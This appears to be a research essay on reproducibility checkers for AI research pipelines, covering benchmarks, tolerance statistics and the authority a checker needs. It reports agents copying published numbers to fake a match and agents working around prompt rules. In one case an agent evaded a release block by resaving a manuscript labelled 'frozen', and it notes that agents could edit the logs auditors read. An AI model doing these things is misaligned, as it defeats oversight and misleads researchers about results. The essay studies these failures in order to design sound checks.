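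Researchers can attribute a failed reproduction to the agent only if someone else has reproduced the result. The protocol in *ReproBridge* calls for five people to reproduce each result independently. They work on separate servers, start from the same version of the authors' code and may not use one another's scripts or measurements. Coding agents may help them, but each person must inspect the code that ran and trace the number to the computation that produced it.

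Because people can see the published number, other rules stop them from steering their results towards it. They must choose any unspecified seeds and number of repetitions before looking at the scores. They may not repeat a valid run because its result disagrees with the paper, and they must record failed attempts. Before combining the five results, they check one another's setups against the paper.

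Even with this much effort, the human results agreed with the published number for only 1,029 of the 1,463 results selected (70.3%). For 183 results, the experiment ran but the numbers disagreed. Missing files, software problems or faults in the code blocked another 186, and 65 needed too much computing power or restricted access. When a careful person could not confirm a published result, the reason often had nothing to do with whether the result was true.

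### Honest failures and false successes

A benchmark also needs a rule for grading an agent that fails and admits it. In *RECLAIM*, an auditor running on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the logs and saved outputs of every attempt and rates it from 0 to 10. The auditor can recalculate a score from the saved files, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | The agent reproduced the result, with at most minor caveats |
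| 6 or 7 | The agent measured the right quantity, but the result missed the target or a smaller problem remains |
| 2 to 5 | The attempt failed or fell well short, without serious misconduct |
| 1 | There was too little evidence to grade, but no misrepresentation |
| 0 | The agent broke the integrity rules |

Under these rules, an agent that runs out of time and reports it can still score 3, but one that copies the published number into its results scores 0. A program sets the score to 0 whenever the auditor records a serious violation, even if the auditor gave a higher score. Distinguishing reported shortfalls from cheating would also be useful in a pipeline, because penalizing every failed reproduction would give a checker a reason to fake a match.

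The rubric is not entirely consistent, because some of its wording assigns 0 to a number with no record of a run behind it, which could also fit the description of a 1. The agents could also edit the logs that the auditor read, and no program checked for such edits. Three people independently graded the 396 attempts that started, and the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. Only one person graded each attempt, so it is unknown how often two people would have disagreed.

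Wang and colleagues compared their auditors' judgments with those of two people who examined 818 outcomes together and found 39 invalid ones. Codex caught 31 of the invalid outcomes, missing about a fifth, and Claude caught 24, missing more than a third. Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes.

### Social science and physics

Most research on re-execution in social science uses older models. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One agent installs the software and plans the run, another runs the scripts and saves the results, and a third compares them with the paper. The system had to give each of 112 papers one of four scores, from "irreproducible" to "fully reproducible". Its score matched the benchmark's for 44.6% of papers, compared with 36.6% for the best earlier system.

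The system correctly identified 85% of the irreproducible papers but also called 35% of the reproducible ones irreproducible. These figures are connected, since a system that gives the lowest score whenever it gets stuck will catch most papers that really don't run. In 14 of the 32 false alarms, the system failed to set up the software, and in seven it ran the wrong script or ran scripts in the wrong order. In another six, the code ran, but the system hadn't saved the output or couldn't match it to the right table or figure. Two of the remaining five may have been errors in the benchmark's labels.

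Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent that runs the code should score the result. On a sample of 30 papers, the system with separate agents gave 13 correct scores, while a version that used one agent for both jobs gave nine. That favours using separate agents, but a difference of four papers could easily be chance.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder task. They chose 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced, and gave the agents the data and a description of the methods but not the original code. They also withheld each paper and its results, because agents in early versions of the experiment often copied the published numbers. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were current in early 2026.

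Between 78% and 91% of the regression coefficients each agent produced had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best agent, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. These figures leave out coefficients the agents failed to produce, and some large mismatches were only differences in units, such as dollars and cents.

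Kohler and colleagues attributed the largest share of the mismatches to papers that did not describe their own code fully or correctly. One paper didn't specify which number stood for the Democratic Party in its data. One agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200, so an underspecified paper doesn't always cause a failure. A language model traced the causes by comparing the original code with the agent's, so the breakdown by cause is uncertain.

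Repeated attempts also gave different answers. When two agents tried 20 of the papers three times each, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between attempts, though the grades for whole tables were more stable. If a checker has to write the analysis itself, one mismatched coefficient from one attempt is therefore weak evidence that the producer made an error.

Brodeur and colleagues (2026, PNAS) compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams on reproducing social-science results. AI-assisted teams showed no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors. AI-led teams succeeded in 37% of their reproductions. The study used ChatGPT as it was in 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current agents. They still suggest that a tool can help people finish a reproduction without helping them notice what is wrong with the research.

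Re-execution can also reveal problems that reading misses. A re-execution of 111 physics papers raised concerns about 42% of them, approximately, and 97.7% of the concerns emerged only after execution. This supports running code much more strongly than the small improvement Yue and colleagues measured in FactReview. But a concern isn't a confirmed error, and the success rates in other fields suggest some could come from the re-execution itself.

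### A tolerance for the five-seed mean

In the five-seed example, A's advantage was 3.0, 2.5, 1.9, 1.0 and −2.1 points, with a mean of 1.26, but the producer reported 2.1. Whether a re-run exposes the error depends on which seeds the checker uses and how it sets the tolerance.

Suppose first that the checker repeats the original five seeds. The result should be very close to 1.26, although differences in hardware or software may change it slightly. To measure that variation, Wang and colleagues' method uses five complete reproductions. Each one runs all five seeds and produces one mean. In this example, the five means might be 1.20, 1.27, 1.31, 1.24 and 1.28. If x̄ is their average and s their standard deviation, the tolerance on either side of x̄ is the larger of:

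2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 0.01 × |x̄|

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for there being only five observations. The second term keeps the tolerance from shrinking to zero when all five reproductions agree exactly. Here x̄ is 1.26 and s is about 0.042, so the first term is 0.13. The acceptable range is 1.13 to 1.39, and the reported 2.1 is far outside it.

Now suppose that the checker runs five new seeds instead. The five original results have a standard deviation of 2.02, and both the old mean and the new one are uncertain. The tolerance is:

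2.78 × 2.02 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 3.55

A new mean anywhere from −2.29 to 4.81 would be compatible with the original runs, so the false 2.1 would easily pass the check. Running more new seeds would help only a little, because the uncertainty in the original five runs would remain. Even with unlimited new runs, the tolerance would be about 2.5 points.

A checker could also misapply the first formula by treating the five single-seed results as five complete reproductions. Then s would be 2.02 and the tolerance 6.1 points, so almost any claim would pass. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting a multi-seed mean as one observation.

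| What the checker compares | Acceptable range | Would 2.1 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete reproductions with the original seeds | 1.13 to 1.39 | No |
| One mean over five new seeds | −2.29 to 4.81 | Yes |
| Five single-seed results, wrongly treated as means | −4.88 to 7.40 | Yes |
| A fixed tolerance of 5% around 1.26 | 1.20 to 1.32 | No |

The fixed 5% tolerance works here only if the checker uses the original seeds. With new seeds, a correct and honestly reported mean of 1.26 would fail about 96% of the time if the results are normally distributed. A percentage tolerance works especially badly for a difference close to zero, because the tolerance shrinks with the difference while the random variation stays the same.

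To test a reproducibility claim, the checker should therefore re-run the original seeds.

### How to read a failed reproduction

A mismatch can have several causes, and Wang and colleagues' model of measurement error helps to separate them. Let Y be the number from the re-run and μ the average result of running the intended experiment correctly many times. Then:

Y = μ + D + ε

D is the shift that occurs if the re-run departs from the intended experiment, and ε is random variation. Running the same procedure more often averages out ε but leaves D unchanged. If the producer reported p, the mismatch is:

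Y − p = D + ε − (p − μ)

The last term, p − μ, is the part of the difference that comes from the producer. It may reflect a lucky run or a false claim. A checker sees only the total difference, so it has to find out which part is large.

| Cause | Typical sign | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation (ε) | Repeated runs scatter around the reported number | Use the original seeds, or measure the spread |
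| Missing detail (D) | Two reasonable settings give different results | Look for the setting in the plan or log, then ask the producer |
| Checker error (D) | The re-run also misses a value known to be correct | Fix the setup before judging the claim |
| False claim (p − μ) | The planned experiment consistently gives another number, and its records agree | Identify the step where the reported number went wrong |

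Researchers can't always tell why a reproduction failed, even with complete logs. In *RECLAIM*, 76 attempts carried out the right experiment but missed the target. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was agent error or differences in seeds or hardware, because they had no human reproductions on the same computers for comparison.

A re-run can also fail because the released code is faulty, even when the published result is sound. In one *ReproBridge* paper, the released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent using that code measured a loss of 8.898 (lower is better), while the paper reported 2.303. After Opus 5 corrected the labels, an agent got 2.288, so the published number was sound. In such a case, a checker should reject the claim that the released code reproduces the result, without accusing the researchers of inventing the number.

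The dropped seed is easier to diagnose. If the checker re-runs the planned experiment and gets 1.26, and the five saved results also average 1.26, random variation or a faulty setup is unlikely to explain why the reported number differs.

### What carries over to a pipeline's own files

A checker inside a pipeline avoids many of the problems that cause agents to fail when they try to reproduce published papers. The software may still be installed on the same machine, and the checker can often find the producer's settings and seeds in the logs. If a detail is missing, it can ask the producer. Success rates on published papers, especially those without code, may therefore underestimate how often a checker inside a pipeline would succeed.

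Agents can reproduce more results when the files they receive are in usable order. Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 three kinds of material for 287 results from 12 papers. It reproduced 73.9% of the results with the papers' original code, 81.2% with the code, scripts and logs left by another agent's reproduction, and 93.0% with a full prepared package. A pipeline that only keeps its working folder is probably closest to the second case.

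Removing any part of the package lowered the success rate:

| Part removed | Drop in success (points) |
|---|---|
| Repaired code | 5.2 |
| Environment setup | 4.5 |
| Guide to settings and decisions | 3.8 |
| Launch scripts | 3.1 |

Preparing a package after the research cost about $140 per paper in model fees. The three Claude models would have to repeat the full set of reproductions eight to 13 times before the savings from cheaper re-runs covered that cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash would need about 76 repeats because it costs much less to run, so each repeat saves less. Few pipelines will check the same result that often. The producer could instead record its installation commands, settings and reasons as it works. This should cost less than reconstructing them later, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

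A prepared package can also pass on mistakes. Across the four agents, 136 attempts that had succeeded with the original code failed with the package, while 813 changed from failure to success. Some of the new failures were due to time limits or random variation, but a package can contain a wrong setting that every later agent copies. The same can happen when a pipeline's checker reuses the producer's scripts, which is another reason to take the list of runs from the plan.

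The checker also doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment. *RECLAIM* tests the cheapest experiment that supports a paper's main claim, and a pipeline could similarly re-run only one or two seeds. If the fifth result file were missing, re-running A and B on seed 5 would recover the −2.1 with about a fifth of the full experiment's compute. When all five files exist, recalculating the average takes almost no compute, and the checker can save its GPU time for results whose origin is in doubt.

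The share of wrong claims in a pipeline may also differ from the share in published papers, which makes those papers an uncertain guide. If it were 5% instead of 30%, only about one in three of Opus 5's failed reproductions with the original code would point to a real error, instead of four in five. Developers can estimate their own checker's failure rate by running it on studies that people have already reproduced, with the environment and time limits it will have in normal use.

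## What authority the checker needs

Suppose the checker re-runs the five planned seeds and finds a mean of 1.26, but the paper still reports 2.1. If the checker can only comment, the producer can ignore it. Giving it the power to block the paper would stop this error, but it would also hold up sound papers it misjudges.

### Nine powers and their costs

A developer can give a checker any combination of these powers:

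| Power | What goes wrong without it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read all records | The checker sees only what the producer chose to report | Storage, reading time and exposure of confidential files |
| Demand missing files | A claim with a lost file stays unresolved | The producer must find or recreate the file |
| Spend compute on a re-run | The checker can't recover a lost result or test the code | GPU time, and false alarms if it sets up the run wrongly |
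| Annotate a claim | Minor doubts never reach the reader | Little, but people can ignore a note |
| Return work | Nobody has to correct the error | Another round for both agents |
| Block release | A wrong claim goes out despite the objection | Sound claims wait or never appear |
| Decide the verdict | The producer rules on its own result | One mistaken checker can settle the matter |
| Stop a run | Work based on a known error continues | Valid work in the same run stops too |
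| Escalate to a person | Two agents can repeat the same disagreement | A person's time, and a delay |

A demand for missing files works only if the producer can't resubmit the same folder. In AFS, the platform described in *Research-Native by Construction*, a writing agent once reported that it had too little material and ended its run. It had produced every expected file, so AFS recorded the run as completed, and the coordinating agent restarted the writing agent with the same inputs. AFS now refuses to restart a blocked agent until its inputs or the files it depends on have changed. The refusal message lists the options, which include asking a person.

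Blocking one result loses much less correct work than stopping the whole project. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) compared the two policies on two small scientific workflows, each with two outputs that depended on a shared early step. The 60 test cases, 40 of them with a planted fault, had 120 outputs in total. The system released 48 correct outputs when a failed check stopped everything and 64 when it stopped only the affected branch. Neither policy released a wrong output, so stopping everything withheld 16 more correct outputs without preventing any additional errors.

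Stopping a run for lack of progress is also risky, because an agent may be waiting for a long calculation. AFS ends a run after six identical responses that change nothing in the project. It sends a slow agent a reminder every 15 turns but never ends a run for slowness alone. As a result, one experiment agent reached turn 153 and used 17.5 million tokens without any limit stopping it.

A developer can let a checker block a claim from the paper without letting it give the verdict on what is wrong with the claim. Someone else can decide whether the claim is false or only lacks support, a distinction included in MatHarness's seven verdicts.

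### What the checker may not do

The checker should not edit the work. If it replaces 2.1 with 1.26 and then approves the paper, it has reviewed its own correction. It should return the paper with the number it found and let the producer make the change. AFS enforces a similar separation by letting each agent write only to its own folder.

A checker's comments can also enter the work by accident. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a group of agents that tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. The agents shared a library of lemmas, small results that can help prove larger ones. The system extracted lemmas from reviews as well as from attempted proofs, and 24 of the 93 it added came from criticism of rejected arguments. In one case, a reviewer corrected a value to show that a proof failed, and the system stored the correction as a lemma.

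Of the 1,469 answers that later agents received from the library, 174 cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to further errors. A pipeline can avoid the problem by keeping each comment attached to the claim it criticizes.

The checker should not change the success criterion either. Suppose that, under the plan, a method counts as better only when the 95% interval excludes zero. A checker that relaxes this rule after seeing the interval could pass a method that didn't meet it, and one that tightens the rule could block a sound result. Acharya and colleagues' system fixes each target and tolerance before the work starts, and no agent can alter them. Study contracts allow amendments only with a person's approval.

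Every objection should cite evidence. The producer or a third party can check an objection like "The plan includes seed 5, its result is −2.1, and the average omits it" within a minute, whereas "The result looks unreliable" gives the producer nothing to correct. AFS also requires its strongest gates to include instructions for satisfying them, because its developers found that models learn to look for workarounds when they are refused without being told how to proceed.

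### Who may rule on an experiment in AFS

In AFS, the agent that runs an experiment reports whether the data are credible, whether the run followed the plan and what each planned test found. A separate analysis agent then decides and records whether the hypothesis is supported. The platform lets the experiment agent mark a claim as validated or refuted only if the analysis agent has already reached the same conclusion.

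This separation is incomplete because the analysis agent also writes the plan and chooses the experiments, so it may favour the hypothesis even though it didn't run the test. As another check, a manuscript can't become final until a reviewing agent accepts it.

An experiment also can't start until a frozen plan exists. The developers compared three ways to enforce this rule. An instruction in the prompt was the weakest, because agents under pressure repeated the rule and then worked around it. A check after the run found violations too late. Refusing to start the run was the strongest, because the agent couldn't begin without a plan.

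AFS once had a layer of automatic checks that could end a run. In 324 transcripts from their own projects, the developers found 87 sequences in which an agent failed a check. In 76 of these (87%), the agent never went on to pass. The writing agent ran 17 times under this layer and never finished. The developers kept the checks but removed their power to end runs, and the results now go to the reviewing agent.

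The 87% figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were wrong, because some of that work may have deserved to fail. The developers' examples suggest at least some checks were badly designed. One required five citations, so a focused paper with three good ones would fail, while a weak paper with five scattered through it could pass. Another looked for unauthorized commands after they had executed, when ending the run could no longer undo them.

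Rules can still block sound work in the current version of AFS. In one case, an agent supplied evidence for 12 planned conditions but added the question number to each condition's name. The program found no matching names, so it counted none of the conditions as met and kept the writing from starting. AFS now gives agents the exact names in advance and lists them again if there is a mismatch.

A block must also cover every route to release. In one project, the coordinating agent tried to finalize a manuscript that the reviewer had sent back for revision. When the platform blocked this, the agent saved the file again with the label "frozen" and recorded the block as its reason. AFS now rejects any file saved with that label.

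All of this comes from the developers, who report no benchmark and present two completed projects only as illustrations. In the larger one, which took about 50 hours, the reviewing agent used 42.5 million of the 200.9 million tokens, or 21%. Nobody has measured how many errors that reviewing caught.

### Reviewers that always approve or always reject

A reviewer can have the formal power to block work and never use it. Acharya and colleagues added a language-model reviewer to their system and required its approval before any release. The controller passed it only results with no failed check or open problem, which it was prompted to approve. It could reject a result if the evidence was contradictory, but it never did.

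The reviewer approved all 846 results it saw, including 132 that were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B each had 44 wrong results, of which the system released 37 and replaced the other seven before release because of new evidence. The reviewer's verdicts were right 84.4% of the time only because that share of the results was correct, and its Cohen's kappa was 0, which means its agreement with the truth was no better than chance.

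Under an earlier prompt, the reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever optional checks had not run. Any answer other than approval blocked the release, so nothing was released in one pilot setup. Acharya and colleagues revised the prompt once, and the reviewer then approved everything. They acknowledge that the test does not measure the reviewer's judgment.

More thorough checks did reduce errors. Under fixed rules that never triggered the optional checks, the system released 83 correct outputs and 37 wrong ones. When it ran those checks on every candidate, it released 112 correct outputs and no wrong ones, at more than twice the cost. The same team designed both the faults and the checks, so a developer facing unfamiliar errors may get worse results.

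Xu and colleagues' proof-search system accepted a claimed proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. If a reviewer crashed or returned an answer that the program couldn't read, the system recorded a rejection. Claude's review failed in this way for 10 of the 12 proofs that reached this stage, so the system rejected those 10 whatever the other reviewers decided. The runs ended normally, and the system didn't warn the operator.

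Requiring unanimity makes such failures more damaging. If each of three reviewers fails independently 5% of the time, at least one fails in about 14% of reviews, and the system rejects the work whatever the others decide. The pipeline should record "no answer" separately from "reject", retry the failed review and alert the operator if it fails again.

Removing the other reviewers would have been worse. Gemini accepted three proofs that GPT rejected, each claiming to solve the open problem, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged these proofs, and Gemini may have been right about one, but the problem is still officially open. The evidence comes from only three runs on a single problem.

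Whether to block work when a check fails to run depends on how much harm could come from letting the work continue. AFS lets an agent restart if it can't tell whether the inputs have changed, because an unnecessary run does little harm. Announcing a false proof is more serious, so Xu and colleagues had reason to withhold approval when a reviewer crashed, but they were wrong to treat the crash as a judgment on the proof.

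Developers can detect both kinds of broken reviewer before using them by submitting results they know are right and results they know are wrong, then confirming that the reviewer can pass the first group and reject the second. They should also crash a reviewer on purpose to see whether the operator finds out.

### What a false block costs

The checker in the earlier 100-claim example blocks 21 wrong claims and seven sound ones. Let E be the cost of releasing a wrong claim and B the cost of blocking a sound one. Compared with releasing everything, blocking saves 21E and costs 7B. Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, it pays when:

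21E > 7B, or E > B/3

A released error therefore only has to cost more than a third of a false block. The threshold rises if the checker blocks more sound work or if errors are rarer. The other rows here use the counts from earlier sections:

| Checker | Wrong claims blocked | Sound claims blocked | Blocking pays if one released error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example, with 30 of 100 claims wrong | 21 | 7 | 0.33 false blocks |
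| Checks with GPT-6 Astra's error rates from VerifierBench | 28 | 23 | 0.8 false blocks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, blocking whatever it can't reproduce | 30 | 41 | 1.4 false blocks |
| The example, with 50 of 1,000 claims wrong | 35 | 95 | 2.7 false blocks |

The first and last rows describe the same checker. On a careful producer's work, it needs a much stronger reason to block.

The harm from a false block also depends on whether the blocked claim is later recovered. Suppose losing a sound claim for good wastes ten hours of work, while a temporary block wastes one. If nine in ten blocked claims are recovered, a false block wastes 1.9 hours on average. If only 13% are recovered, as in AFS's old checking layer, it wastes about 8.8 hours. In the 100-claim example, blocking is worthwhile only if a released error wastes more than 0.6 hours at the higher recovery rate, or 2.9 hours at the lower one.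 A developer can therefore reduce the harm from a strict checker by making it easy to correct and resubmit work.

The same costs give a rule for individual claims. If a claim has probability p of being wrong, releasing it costs pE on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Release is cheaper when:

p < B / (B + E)

Acharya and colleagues use this rule and treat releasing an error as five times as bad as blocking a correct result. Their system therefore releases a result only if its estimated chance of being wrong is below one in six. The claims that pass the checker in the 100-claim example would meet this standard, because nine of the 72 are wrong, or one in eight. If releasing an error were more than seven times as bad as blocking a correct result, those claims would need further checks before release.

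Annotating flagged claims works better than blocking them only if readers can investigate the flags and tell which are right. A pipeline could give this work to a designated person. If readers instead discard some of the flagged claims at random, annotation reduces the benefits and drawbacks of blocking in the same proportion.

### The case for leaving the verdict to people

Some developers want people to make the final decision because automated reviewers can miss errors that their rules don't cover. A person may notice that a rule is wrong. People also don't share a language model's training, and someone has to be accountable for what a project publishes.

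Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe Brain Researcher, a system for analyzing brain-imaging data that divides authority between researchers and agents:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Question, permitted analyses, required checks and scope of the claim | The researcher |
| Whether to start the analysis | The researcher, or an agent following a preset policy in autonomous mode |
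| Whether the results pass the checks | The review software |
| Status of each claim | The review software, using explicit rules |
| Cases that the software refers to a person | The researcher or another expert |
| Interpretation and writing | The researcher |

The review software can accept, qualify, revise, block, reject or defer a claim. Its rules distinguish errors that invalidate a result, such as letting test data influence training, from debatable choices that call for a warning or another analysis. People set the limits of the software's authority but don't rule on every claim themselves.

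One project showed why a person still needs to inspect the work. The researchers predicted that people with schizophrenia would differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the analysis and counted any statistically significant result as support, even if the connections within networks differed more. Almost every version of the analysis then seemed to support the hypothesis, and the review software did not flag this.

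A person found the error by reading the code and comparing the results. After the correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis, and all 12 came from two of the four connectivity measures. Chen and colleagues then added software checks that can be applied to later studies, one that tests the direction of effects and one that warns whenever a general-purpose agent takes over.

Chen and colleagues also tested the review software on 60 constructed cases. It accepted none of the 16 invalid cases and blocked none of the five valid ones. The other 39 warranted warnings. Five valid cases are too few to estimate how often the software blocks valid work, since a checker that blocked a third of it would still pass all five about 13% of the time. The researchers also assembled the cases after adding the direction check.

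AFS's reviewing agent missed a similar error over four rounds in a physics simulation that ran overnight. The plan specified a weighted calculation, but the draft reported an unweighted result. That result met the planned standard for agreement with the known answer, while the weighted result did not. After a person pointed out the mismatch, the system changed its conclusion from supported to refuted.

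Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, make a broader case for expert judgment. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model encounters unfamiliar data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

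They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The expert called this "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had made the same objection, but it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the research.

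The power to return work was therefore not enough. On one of the projects, ten rounds of review all ended in "weak reject", but the agent never tried a new approach. A person with authority over the project could have told the agent to abandon the plan or stop. An automated reviewer could have the same authority, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers recognized good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

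This study assessed research merit, though, and provides little evidence about reproducibility. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their results. A reproducibility checker might have passed both papers. The experts had also already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made their judgments harsher.

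These examples support giving people the final decision on merit and on disputes about what a result means. They are weaker support for having a person confirm every number, because people miss errors too. In AFS's 50-hour project, the human investigator quoted "4x" from memory, and the reviewing agent caught that the recorded figure was 43%. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, human-only teams found more major errors than AI-assisted ones, but the AI tool dates from 2024.

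### How much of the work people can review

Expert review takes too long for most pipelines. Grading each paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study took days, which is why they studied only two. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of researchers' time Brain Researcher required. A person with too many claims to review may also start approving them without looking, which would be no better than the release-control reviewer that approved everything.

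A checker can reduce the load by deciding which claims a person reviews. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing all 100 claims in the example takes 50 hours, while reviewing only the 28 that the checker blocks takes 14. If the person always judges correctly, the seven sound claims among those 28 get through and the 21 errors stay out. The nine errors that the checker passed still reach the reader.

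Let r be the cost of one human review. Sending the 28 blocked claims to a person costs 28r and avoids seven false blocks, so it is worthwhile when:

28r < 7B, or r < B/4

Reviewing the other 72 claims finds nine more errors, or one for every eight reviews, so it is worthwhile only if releasing an error is worse than doing eight more reviews. A developer might do this before publishing a medical result but not for an early experiment that someone will repeat anyway. Reviewing a random sample of the passed claims takes less work and still gives an estimate of how often the checker misses errors.

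The pipeline also needs a plan for when nobody answers an escalation. An overnight project could stop at the first question and lose the rest of the night, or continue with a claim that a person would have rejected. AFS lets the user choose in advance which kinds of decision it may make alone, but high-risk actions and requests for permission always wait for a person. AFS saves the work before asking. A pipeline could also set a disputed claim aside and continue with experiments that don't depend on it.

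### Data editors and bank validators

Journals and banks have given human checkers similar powers. Under a policy the American Economic Association adopted in 2019, a data editor checks the data and code behind a paper before the association's journals publish it. The data editor's team looks for missing files and, where it has access to the data, runs the code. If the results don't match, the authors have to correct or explain the difference.

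The journal's other editors judge whether a paper is important and accept it on the condition that it passes the data editor's check. The data editor's role is close to that of a reproducibility checker that can demand files, re-run work and hold up publication but leaves the merit of the research to someone else. Checking only papers that the journal intends to publish reduces the team's workload, but errors surface after the authors and reviewers have done most of their work. A pipeline can check earlier.

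Banks check the models they use to price assets, estimate losses and make loans. In 2011, two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that called for "effective challenge" of these models. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. How well this works depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. The detailed rules may have changed since.

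The three conditions apply well to an AI checker:

| Condition | In a bank | In a research pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Validators are separate enough from the developers to criticize their work | The checker gains nothing from finishing or publishing the project |
| Competence | Validators understand the model and its use | The checker can read the records, run the code and recognize the errors |
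| Influence | Validators have enough authority for managers to act on their findings | The checker can return or block work, or bring in a person who can |

The reviewer in the release-control study had the authority to withhold approval, but its instructions gave it almost no reason to do so. Claude's failed reviews in the proof search had influence even though they involved no judgment. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers identified many of the right problems but couldn't make the agents change course.

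Under the bank guidance, validation also continues after a model first passes, because changes in its data or use can make it unreliable. The same problem arises in a research pipeline if its language model, tools or instructions change after the checker is tested. The main difference from both human precedents is volume, since a journal or bank can assign a specialist to each important case, while agents can produce claims faster than specialists can read them. A pipeline therefore has to use software to settle routine cases, such as whether the average includes seed 5, and leave disputes about the rule or the evidence to people.
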